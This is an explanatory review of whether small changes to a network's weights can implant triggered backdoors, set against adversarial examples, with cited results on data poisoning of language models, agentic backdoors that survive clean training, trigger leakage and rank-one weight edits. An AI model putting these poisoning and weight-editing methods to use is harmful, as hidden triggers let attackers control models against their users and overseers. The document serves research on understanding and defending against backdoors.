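# Whether small changes to a neural network's weights can implant behaviours, as adversarial examples change its outputs

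## What it would mean to implant a behaviour through the weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set during training. After training, people usually leave the weights alone and change only the input, such as a photograph or a question. Researchers have known for over a decade that a tiny, deliberate change to the input can make a well-trained network err. A newer question is whether a small change to the weights can have a comparable effect, and especially whether it can implant a hidden, controllable behaviour in a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots.

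### A function of two things

A neural network can be written as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ (theta) represents all its weights. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) uses this form for image classifiers, where x is a list of pixel values and the output is a list of probabilities, one per class. The network's label is the class with the highest probability. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses p(y | x, θ) for language models, meaning the probability of a response y given the prompt x and the weights θ.

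A network's output depends on its input x and its weights θ, and either can be changed. The input space is the set of all inputs the network can receive, and the parameter space, or weight space, is the set of all values its weights can take. A trained network is a single point in weight space, with one coordinate per weight, or about a billion coordinates for a small language model. A change to x applies to one run only, while a change to θ stays in place for every later input. Most of the difficulty of implanting a behaviour comes from the inputs on which the network was meant to behave as before.

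The network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds other adjustable constants (which count as weights here), and passes each result through a simple non-linear function. The results are the next layer's input. In a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the picture, and the network applies the same small table of weights, called a filter, to every patch.

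Language models start by splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, one model's software splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. Most current language models are transformers. Their layers combine the multiplication just described with attention, a step that determines how much one token's numbers depend on those of the others.

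Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the right answers. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training computes the gradient, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Fine-tuning is the same process starting from an already trained network. The same calculus also gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input pixel when the weights are held fixed.

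### How small is small

If δ is the change to the weights θ, the new weights are θ + δ. There are three natural ways to measure the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single weight, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The third measure is the number of weights changed.

These measures of size can disagree badly. In a network with a million weights, moving every weight by 0.001 gives a largest change of 0.001, a length of 1 and a count of one million. Moving one weight by 1 gives a largest change of 1, the same length and a count of one. "A tiny change" is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is named, and if only six weights changed, those six may still have changed enormously.

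Adversarial changes to an image are kept small so that a person looking at it will not notice them, but people don't inspect weights this way. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) justify their limit on the largest weight change partly by analogy with images and partly because software that stores weights at lower precision already shifts every weight slightly through rounding. They also report changes as a percentage of the size of the original weights, which makes networks of different scale easier to compare.

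### Adversarial examples, backdoors and triggers

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a trained network gives a wrong or chosen output while its weights stay the same. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain mark, called the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a policy with two branches, in which the model draws its response from one distribution if the trigger is in the prompt and from its normal distribution if not. A trigger can be a word, a patch of pixels, a writing style, a sentence structure or, formally, any yes-or-no property of the input.

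Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in models nobody has tampered with, and backdoors as something an attacker adds. Someone making an adversarial example has to find an input that fools the network as it is, whereas someone making a backdoor first picks a mark and then makes the network respond to it. Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because networks are supposed to recognise particular features and treat them specially.

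The usual way to install a backdoor is to poison the training data. Gu and colleagues (2017) added marked copies of training images, with labels of the attacker's choosing, and then trained as normal. On handwritten digits with a one-pixel mark, the error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of marked images did not get the chosen label. A traffic-sign detector trained this way classified over 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a small sticker. For language models, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Hu, Hu and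 colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus and then trained the models further on clean data to act as command-line agents. In the 4-billion-weight model, the backdoor survived this further training. Its success rate was 92.7% for one kind of trigger and 10.5% for another, under a generous rule that counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works.

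Poisoning also changes the weights, but indirectly, because the attacker supplies examples and training determines the resulting weights. Gu and colleagues briefly allowed that an attacker might instead set the weights by hand. Garg and colleagues focused on small changes to an existing network's weights. They argue that a backdoor is fairly easy to get if the attacker can train a network from scratch and end up with any weights. Requiring the altered network to stay close to the original makes the problem much more demanding and more like that of adversarial examples.

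### Four things "implanting" could mean

The weakest sense is general damage, where the new weights make the network worse at its job overall. Garg and colleagues set aside as trivial the possibility that some change to the weights can do this, though how *few* weights it takes is more interesting. Damage gives whoever caused it very little control, because they don't choose how the output is wrong.

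A more specific behaviour is a chosen error on one input. For example, someone could change the weights so that the network labels one photograph of a cat "dog" and treats everything else as before. This is the closest equivalent to an adversarial example, except that the network is changed instead of the picture. The change may do no more than make the network memorise an exception.

Implanting a behaviour tied to a trigger requires much more, because the behaviour has to work on inputs that weren't used to make the change. The network must recognise the trigger in a sentence or image it has never received before, override its usual response, and otherwise behave as before. In effect, the change adds a small conditional rule. People who worry about implanted behaviours mostly have this kind in mind.

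Changing the weights might also give a network a new ability, meaning that it can do something the original could not do under any prompt. It is hard to tell whether an ability is new. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, mention an edit to 0.016% of a small language model's weights that repaired its tendency to fall into loops while reasoning. The edited model solves problems that the original failed, but perhaps the original could already reason and the edit only removed an obstacle. A backdoor does not need a new ability. For example, a sentiment classifier altered to answer "negative" whenever it meets a certain symbol could already answer "negative" before the change.

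### Why a high success rate proves little

Papers first report the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) counts only inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's target. Otherwise, if the target were zero, a picture of a zero that the network labels correctly would count as a successful attack.

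A network that gives the attacker's answer to every input has an attack success rate of 100%, but it has no backdoor, because the trigger makes no difference to its output. With ten equally common classes, its clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger, would be only 10%. But clean accuracy can still be high when one class is much more common than the others. Suppose 95% of incoming mail is legitimate and the attacker wants spam marked legitimate. A filter that passes every message has a clean accuracy of 95% and an attack success rate of 100%, though it has no backdoor either. The false positive rate, which is the share of untriggered inputs from other classes that receive the attacker's label, reveals the problem. It is 100% here, because the filter marks all spam as legitimate even without the trigger.

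Real experiments have produced networks close to this extreme. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Chang, Kanhere and colleagues (2026) used several kinds of visual trigger to poison the fine-tuning of a model that answers questions about images. The table compares two of their models with the constant network and with an image classifier whose weights Wang and colleagues rewrote using a language model.

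| Network | Attack success | Clean accuracy | False positives | Near-trigger leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the attacker's answer (ten equal classes, by arithmetic) | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Patch trigger, heavy poisoning (Chang and colleagues) | 96.2% | 4.6% | 94.0% | 96.4–97.0% |
| Rewritten image classifier (Wang and colleagues) | 100% | 69.5% | 24.4% | not measured |
| Icon trigger, light poisoning (Chang and colleagues) | 99.4% | 72.4% | 1.4% | 99.2–99.6% |

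The patch trigger raises the rate of the attacker's answer only from 94.0% to 96.2%, which is barely a backdoor. The rewritten classifier does have a backdoor, but the edit also makes it less accurate on ordinary images. Its clean accuracy was 92% before the edit, and afterwards it gives the attacker's label to about a quarter of the ordinary images from other classes.

Two icons that merely resemble the trigger set off the icon model's behaviour practically every time, although the model looks close to perfect on clean accuracy and false positives. Its clean accuracy matches that of a model that Chang and colleagues poisoned too lightly for any backdoor to form, and its false positives are rare. These measures can miss the problem because a model that reacts to every odd symbol will look selective if the test set contains no odd symbols. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner holding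 their mark was always dark in ordinary digit images. This rules out false positives on those images, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a bright pixel one place over.

Near-trigger leakage measures this directly. It is the backdoor's effect on inputs that resemble the trigger but don't match it exactly. Liu and colleagues test each review in six versions, which are a clean one, one with the exact trigger, and four with near misses, such as the same symbol doubled or placed elsewhere. The first edits in their experiments raised the error rate on the worst near miss by an average of 24.7 to 54.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Part of a trigger can also set off the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from the trigger phrase did so about half the time in one very small model, and they saw no clear pattern by model size.

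A leaky backdoor, one that also responds to inputs it wasn't meant for, still seems best described as a backdoor, but with a broader trigger than its maker intended. The real trigger is the whole set of inputs that turn the behaviour on. Selectivity, meaning how well the behaviour is confined to its intended inputs, is therefore a matter of degree, and it is known only relative to the similar inputs that someone thought to test.

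Average accuracy can also change little while a model's behaviour changes more. With one of the stickers in the traffic-sign experiment, average accuracy on clean signs fell by 2.9 points, which Gu and colleagues call comparable to the original, but accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. In a case reported by Liu and colleagues, errors on positive reviews rose by 0.73 points and errors on negative reviews fell by 0.55. These changes nearly cancelled, so overall accuracy moved by only 0.09 points, although an average of 46.5 individual answers flipped per test set. They therefore count errors in each direction separately.

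Testing whether a weight change implanted a behaviour also requires running the same triggered inputs through the original network. If the trigger works on that network too, it is an adversarial pattern, and the new weights did not cause the behaviour. Hu and colleagues ran this control, and their unpoisoned models never produced the attacker's command on any prompt.

### The question in its exact form

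Garg and colleagues state the goal in two equations. The altered model should agree with the original on every normal input, and should give the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present. Agreement is stricter than equal accuracy, since two models can score the same while erring on different inputs. Experiments can check agreement only on a finite sample, so in practice the requirement becomes agreement on nearly all normal inputs. Inputs that resemble the trigger but don't contain it count as normal. Weights that meet both conditions may exist near the original ones without anyone being able to find them, so an attacker's control depends heavily on whether they can be found.

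So take a trained network with weights θ, a trigger T, an output y* chosen in advance, and a limit ε on one named measure of size. Are there weights θ′ within ε of θ, and can someone find them, such that for nearly all inputs x, including ones that played no part in the search,

- f(x; θ′) = f(x; θ) when x does not contain T, even if it contains something similar, and
- f(x + T; θ′) = y*, where x + T is the input with the trigger added?

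## What small changes to an input can make a network do

Researchers first found adversarial examples in image networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make the network give a label they had chosen. They succeeded with every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a temple or a bus "ostrich" after changes that people could hardly see. The average change was about 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

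Random changes do far less harm. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still labelled about half of them correctly. Changes designed to fool a particular network reduced its accuracy to zero, though they were only about a sixteenth as large.

The aimed changes also sometimes worked on networks they weren't made for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit data. Images altered to fool the first network fooled the second 5.9% of the time, and 43% of the time when the researchers enlarged the changes by about two thirds. Random noise of that larger size caused 2.7% errors. The weakness therefore isn't just an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are rare but densely scattered among ordinary images, much as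 the rational numbers are among the reals.

### Many small pushes in the same direction

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation that needs no pockets. Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If the score s is positive the answer is "cat", and otherwise it is "dog". Suppose an attacker may change each input value by at most ε. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker subtracts ε from every input with a positive weight and adds ε to every input with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of that input's weight, so the total drop is ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

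With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the shift is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5, which takes an image's score from 2 to −3. Under the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, the classifier's output changes from 88% "cat" to 95% "dog", though no input moved by more than 0.05. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the typical shift would be about 0.16. The shift from deliberately chosen changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the shift from random changes grows with the square root of that number. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

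Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are close to linear over short distances, because designers favour components that behave almost linearly and are therefore easy to train. The gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel can then be used in place of a linear model's weight. Their fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by ε, in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25, a network that normally misclassified about 1% of handwritten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That ε is large, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them.

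The linear account also explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so they are vulnerable to changes in similar directions. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a deep network with a simple linear classifier on images altered to fool the deep one. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. They also found that errors fill broad regions along the direction of the change, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets.

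The strict form of this account is false, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced exactly how a network's output changes between an image and its adversarial version. The two images did not lie on the same linear piece of the function, and the output bent more often along the path between them than along paths in random directions. A looser version still seems right, because the pushes only have to add up overall, and a bend need not cancel them.

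### Searching step by step

The direction that raises the loss fastest changes as the image changes, so a single large step can miss an adversarial example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used projected gradient descent in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. This method takes many small steps. It starts from a random point within an allowed distance, ε, of the original image, computes the gradient, and moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, the method moves it back to the limit (the "projection"). It then repeats with a new gradient. Garg and colleagues later applied the same kind of search to weights.

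Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other method that relies only on gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes projected gradient descent as the standard benchmark attack.

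The search is also used in a defence called adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images with their correct labels. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used it to reach 46% accuracy under their strongest attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Defences have since improved but remain incomplete. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each dataset. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

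| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on ordinary images | Best undefended model, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest model in that collection dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. Part of the gap in ordinary accuracy comes from differences in design. The ordinary accuracy of all the defended models was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower than that of undefended models of the same or a similar design, depending on the test.

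Resisting small changes doesn't make a network classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, on each of which two of four robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be 50%, since a person can agree with only one of two disagreeing networks, so the finding is that none of the four did clearly better than the others. Seventeen other robust networks, which weren't used to make the images, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

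### Fragile features

The linear account explains how small changes add up, but not why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the weights pick up real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if this average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, or fragile. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features.

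In their main experiment, they trained a new network on images that look mislabelled to a person. They altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. For example, a bit of alteration made the network take a dog for a cat, and the image was labelled "cat". They then tested the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled images. When they picked the false labels at random, it scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

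The alterations may also have carried a little of the visible appearance of the new class, so a second version of the experiment gave all images of one class the same false label. If all dogs are labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will get real dogs wrong. The new network still scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also holds for real cats.

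This is strong evidence that some adversarial changes exploit useful patterns, but not that all do. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples, built by Preetum Nakkiran, that do not use such patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a philosophical paper from 2020, suggests that people may miss these patterns because their eyesight is limited or because they cannot grasp details spread across a whole image.

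The two accounts fit together well, as the 1,000-input classifier can show. Suppose that each input leans towards the right class by 0.02 on average, but varies randomly by about 0.2. A single input then points to the right class only about 54% of the time. The weighted sum of all 1,000 averages 2 for one class and −2 for the other, varies by only about 0.6, and is right about 99.9% of the time, so any training method that seeks accuracy should use it as a feature. But a change of 0.05 to each input still moves the sum by 5, which is more than enough to reverse its sign. The feature is both accurate and easy to reverse because small effects add up across many inputs.

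Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no widely accepted explanation of adversarial examples. They propose that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attacker can disturb one by slightly activating many others. In their experiments on small artificial networks, networks with more overlap were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. They had only indirect measurements for a real image network. Their proposal also relies on many small effects adding up, but inside the network as well as at its input.

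### One change that works on many images

An ordinary adversarial example is made for one image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern that would work on almost any image. They built it from 10,000 training photographs, changing no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of roughly 250, and tested it on 50,000 others. Across six networks that were well known at the time, adding the pattern changed the network's label for 77.8% to 93.7% of the new images.

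The same pattern works on many images because different images are vulnerable in overlapping directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the shortest label-changing direction for each of many images on one network, and most of these directions lay close to a small shared set. A random pattern built from 100 of the shared directions changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a completely random pattern of the same length.

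A universal perturbation resembles a backdoor trigger, since one fixed mark affects inputs that were not used to make it. However, its maker had little control over the result, as most of the altered images received one of a few dominant labels that the maker had not chosen. In 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues made a targeted version, a patch that makes many networks answer with one chosen class, such as "toaster", when it is placed in view of a camera. Running the same inputs through the network as it was before its weights were changed guards against mistaking such a patch for a backdoor.

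### Making a fixed network do another task

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, used input patterns to make six networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs perform different tasks. They placed a small image, such as a handwritten digit, in the middle of a large one and filled the surrounding frame with a pattern found by gradient search, which was the same for every digit. They also assigned new meanings to ten of the ImageNet labels. In a task of counting squares, for example, "white shark" meant three and "ostrich" meant ten.

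With the weights unchanged, the six networks counted squares with 97.6% to over 99.9% accuracy and classified new handwritten digits with 95.0% to 97.5% accuracy. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs was only 58.6% to 69.1%. Scrambling the digits' pixels, so that they no longer looked like images of anything, had almost no effect on accuracy. One network that had undergone adversarial training still reached 97.5% on digits, so the training did not protect it.

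These changes could be large. The frame could take any pixel values, and in the digit task it had about 266,000 adjustable values, so finding it was a kind of training. Fainter or smaller frames also worked, but less accurately.

The linear explanation cannot account for reprogramming. In a linear model, the score is one sum over the digit's pixels plus another over the frame's pixels. The frame can only add a constant, so it favours the same answer for every digit and doesn't change how the model processes the digit. To reprogram a network, the frame has to interact with the digit, which requires non-linear layers.

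Whether reprogramming works also seems to depend on what the network has learned. When Elsayed and colleagues tried the digit task on six networks with random weights, five reached only 10% to 45% accuracy, though the sixth reached 93%. They suggested that random weights might be badly scaled, which would make a working program harder to find even if one exists. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes later work linking success to how well a network's gradients line up across inputs and to the number of input values. But *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) calls it largely a mystery when and why reprogramming is possible.

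### What stays the same when only the input changes

All of these methods leave the weights unchanged, so the network still gives its original answers on unaltered inputs without any extra work by the attacker. But someone has to add the change to each input, even when the pattern is universal.

An attacker who changes only the input is limited to the computations the network already performs. A reprogramming frame can combine these in ways nobody intended, but it cannot add new ones, and the network's existing weights determine which patterns work. Changing the weights removes this restriction, but the changed network is then not guaranteed to agree with the original on normal inputs.

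## How a change to the weights resembles a change to the input, and where the likeness ends

A network multiplies its inputs by its weights, so changing either can shift the result by the same amount. The match is exact for a single layer and a single input.

### The match within one layer

If a layer's input is x and its table of weights is W, its output before the non-linear step is Wx. Adding η (eta) to the input gives Wx + Wη. Adding Δ (delta) to the weights instead gives Wx + Δx. The two outputs are equal whenever Δx = Wη, and one table that satisfies this is

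Δ = (Wη)xᵀ/‖x‖²

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in x, and (Wη)xᵀ is a table of every product of a number in Wη and a number in x. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, prove that this works for any function that begins by multiplying its input by weights, provided x is not all zeros. Other tables would also work, but Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that this one has the smallest ℓ2 norm. It is a rank-one edit, meaning it responds to one input direction (x) and changes the output in one direction (Wη).

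Suppose a layer has weights W = (1, 2) and receives the input x = (3, 4). Its output is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. Adding η = (0.5, −0.5) to the input gives (3.5, 3.5) and lowers the output by 0.5, to 10.5. Adding Δ = (−0.5 / ‖x‖²)x = (−0.5 / 25)(3, 4) = (−0.06, −0.08) to the weights instead has the same effect. The new weights are (0.94, 1.92), and the output for the original input is 0.94 × 3 + 1.92 × 4 = 10.5.

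A change to the weights resembles a change to the input only when there is a single input. The table compares adding η to each of four inputs with changing the weights by Δ.

| Input | Original output | Shift from adding η to this input | Shift from changing the weights by Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (6, 8) | 22 | −0.5 | −1 |
| (4, 3) | 10 | −0.5 | −0.48 |
| (4, −3) | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |

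η has an effect only when someone adds it to an input, whereas the weight change applies to every input. How far it moves the output depends on the input's overlap with x. The overlap of two inputs is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If x is (3, 4), the input (4, −3) has an overlap with x of 12 − 12 = 0, so the output doesn't move. The input (6, 8) has an overlap of 50, twice the overlap of x with itself, so the output moves twice as far as it does for x. In *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) use the same fact about linear classifiers, where changing one class's weights moves that class's score by the overlap between the change and the input.

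The input (4, 3) resembles (3, 4), and the edit changes its output almost as much, which is a small example of near-trigger leakage. A different weight change, about (0.214, −0.286), still moves the output for (3, 4) by −0.5 and leaves the output for (4, 3) unchanged. But it is 3.6 times as long as Δ, and it moves the output for (4, −3) by 1.71. With only two weights, no other change has both effects. Larger layers have many more possible directions for the change, but no weight change in a linear layer can move the output for (3, 4) without also moving the output for (6, 8), which is the same input doubled.

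Some changes to the weights also have no equivalent change to the input. Suppose a layer has one input and two outputs, each with a weight of 1. The outputs are then equal whatever the input is. Raising one weight to 1.1 makes them differ, which no change to the input could do.

### Steep and flat directions

The gradient can be used to find damaging changes to a network's weights, just as it can for pixels. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this on an image classifier with 72.5% accuracy on ImageNet. Moving every weight by 0.001 in a random direction made almost no difference, but moving every weight by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss cut accuracy to 22.2%. Changing 100 random weights by 1 each also did almost nothing, while doing the same to the 100 weights with the largest gradients cut accuracy to 0.1%,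 the level of guessing.

Some networks were much less sensitive to changes in their weights. A translation model's quality score fell by only 1.7 points from 35.3 when every weight moved by 0.001 along the gradient, although the model collapsed at 0.01. A small language model of an older design hardly changed at 0.001 and got only slightly worse at 0.01. Sensitivity therefore differs a lot between networks and tasks.

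Random changes to the weights do little because almost all of them point in harmless directions. For small changes of a fixed length, the loss rises in proportion to how closely the change lines up with the gradient. With a million weights, a random change typically produces about a thousandth of the largest possible rise. Sun and colleagues conclude that the loss around a trained network is flat in most directions and steep in a few. Adversarial examples follow the same pattern, since random noise added to an input is also mostly harmless.

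But this is only general damage, which is implanting in the weakest sense. Some researchers instead use the steep directions to train better networks. Adversarially trained networks often resist attacks much better on their training images than on new ones. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu et al., 2020) describes one run in which a network withstood attacks on 84% of its training images but only 43% of test images. Wu and colleagues noticed that this gap grew as the loss became sharper, meaning that the loss rose faster when the weights changed.

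Their remedy is to alter the images at each training step to raise the loss, then look for a small weight change that raises it further across the whole batch. They train the network to do well with that change in place, then remove the change. With weight changes limited to 1% of each layer's size, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 54.7% at the end of training, compared with 44.4% without weight changes. Much of this gain comes from preventing a decline late in training. At each method's best point in training, in a run with changes of 0.5%, accuracy was 55.4% with weight changes and 52.8% without. Random weight changes had to be about as large as the weights to flatten the loss as much as these 0.5% changes did.

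However, a flat loss is not enough to make a network robust. Among the methods that Wu and colleagues first compared, stopping adversarial training early gave the flattest loss but not the highest robustness, because the network had not yet learned to resist attacks on its own training images.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) changes the weights in a similar way during training, but it uses ordinary images and aims to improve ordinary accuracy. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) asked whether SAM also protects against adversarial examples. They expected it to because, as described above, a change to the input adds Wη within a layer and a change to the weights adds Δx, so a network that tolerates changes to its weights might also tolerate changes to its input.

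| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SAM | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial training (two versions) | 58.3% and 64.2% | 52.4% and 57.5% |

SAM improved both figures, which supports the link, but adversarial training gave at least twice the protection. The attack was also mild, with a length limit of 32/255, a quarter of the limit Wu and colleagues used with the same measure.

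A simple model in the same work, with one robust feature and many fragile ones, suggests why the protection is weaker. Both methods make the classifier rely more on the robust feature. Suppose each fragile feature averages 0.2 in the direction of the correct class and the allowed change is 0.1. By Zhang, He and colleagues' formulas, adversarial training doubles the relative weight on the robust feature, while SAM raises it by only about 0.7%. They prove this only for a linear classifier, and a change of 0.1 to a weight isn't really the same size as a change of 0.1 to an input. The overlap seems to be partial, so "duality" is a rather strong word for it.

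Other researchers have treated resistance to weight changes as a goal in itself. In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), Tsai, Hsu and colleagues analysed how weight changes affect the margin between the scores of two classes, and designed a loss function to train networks that withstand such changes.

A flat network can still be vulnerable to backdoors. Flatness concerns the average loss on the training examples, and a good backdoor barely affects that loss. A backdoor needs a direction in weight space that is flat for ordinary inputs and steep for triggered ones. Flatness makes directions that are steep for ordinary inputs rarer, which limits general damage, but it doesn't rule out the directions a backdoor needs.

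### Keeping accuracy while losing robustness

A weight change can do harm while leaving ordinary behaviour almost intact. In *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Yu, Wang and Gao (2022) looked for small weight changes that keep a network's accuracy but make it much more vulnerable to adversarial examples. They started with a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results when each weight could change by at most a given percentage of its own value.

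| Weight change | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 45% |
| Random, up to 2% | 80% | 39% |
| Deliberate, up to 2% | 78% | 38% |
| Random, up to 10% | 78% | 34% |
| Deliberate, up to 10% | 77% | 8% |

When each weight could change by up to 10%, the deliberate change removed most of the protection from adversarial training and lowered ordinary accuracy by three points. With a 2% limit, it did hardly more than a random change. The effect therefore depends on the limit, and a 10% change to every weight is not obviously small.

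Yu and colleagues also prove that such weights exist under certain conditions. In a network with one hidden layer, many units can each contribute a little to an adversarial example's effect, so a smaller permitted weight change requires more units. In a deep network, the contributions add up over the layers. With enough layers, a weight change within any fixed limit can lower robustness, by their measure, to any desired degree without reducing accuracy. This reasoning resembles the linear account of adversarial examples. The result for deep networks requires that certain bounds on the network's gradients don't worsen as the number of layers grows, which may not hold for real networks.

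The version published in 2023 extends the existence results to "nearly perfect" changes, whether the limit is on the largest change to any weight or on the number of weights changed. It also reports large losses of robustness in networks trained to be robust by various methods.

The altered network has no backdoor, because it has no fixed trigger and an attacker must still compute an adversarial change for each image. Anyone who knows the standard methods can exploit the weakness. The result still matters for implanting behaviours, because it shows that a weight change can greatly alter how a network responds to unusual inputs while changing its accuracy on ordinary ones by only a few points.

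### A prompt as a change to the weights

A language model can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, although its weights stay the same. Dherin and colleagues explain this through the correspondence between changes to the input and changes to the weights. They show that the prompt has the same effect on the next token as a particular weight change with no prompt.

The argument is the single-layer formula again. In a transformer, attention first combines information from the other tokens, and ordinary layers then process the result. Let a be the output of attention for the current token without the prompt, and a_C the output with it. To the next layer, the prompt is simply a change in its input, η = a_C − a. The matching weight change is

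Δ = W(a_C − a)aᵀ/‖a‖²

This is a rank-one edit, so a prompt of any length has the effect of a structurally simple change to that layer. Most transformers carry the output of attention past these layers and add it back later, which requires a second adjustment elsewhere. In a 10-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, each block produced the same output with the prompt as with the changed weights, to about one part in a million.

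Other researchers have extended the result to more realistic designs. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers later blocks, tokens other than the last, and the rescaling steps that real transformers contain, but tests the result only on simple regression tasks. Goldwaser and colleagues tested the result on Google's Gemma 3 models and on another language model, Falcon. One test prompt asked for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. With the right weight changes and no prompt, Gemma produced the same tokens as with the prompt. When the software stored numbers less precisely, agreement fell to 87.5%, but a more stable version of the calculation restored it to 100%.

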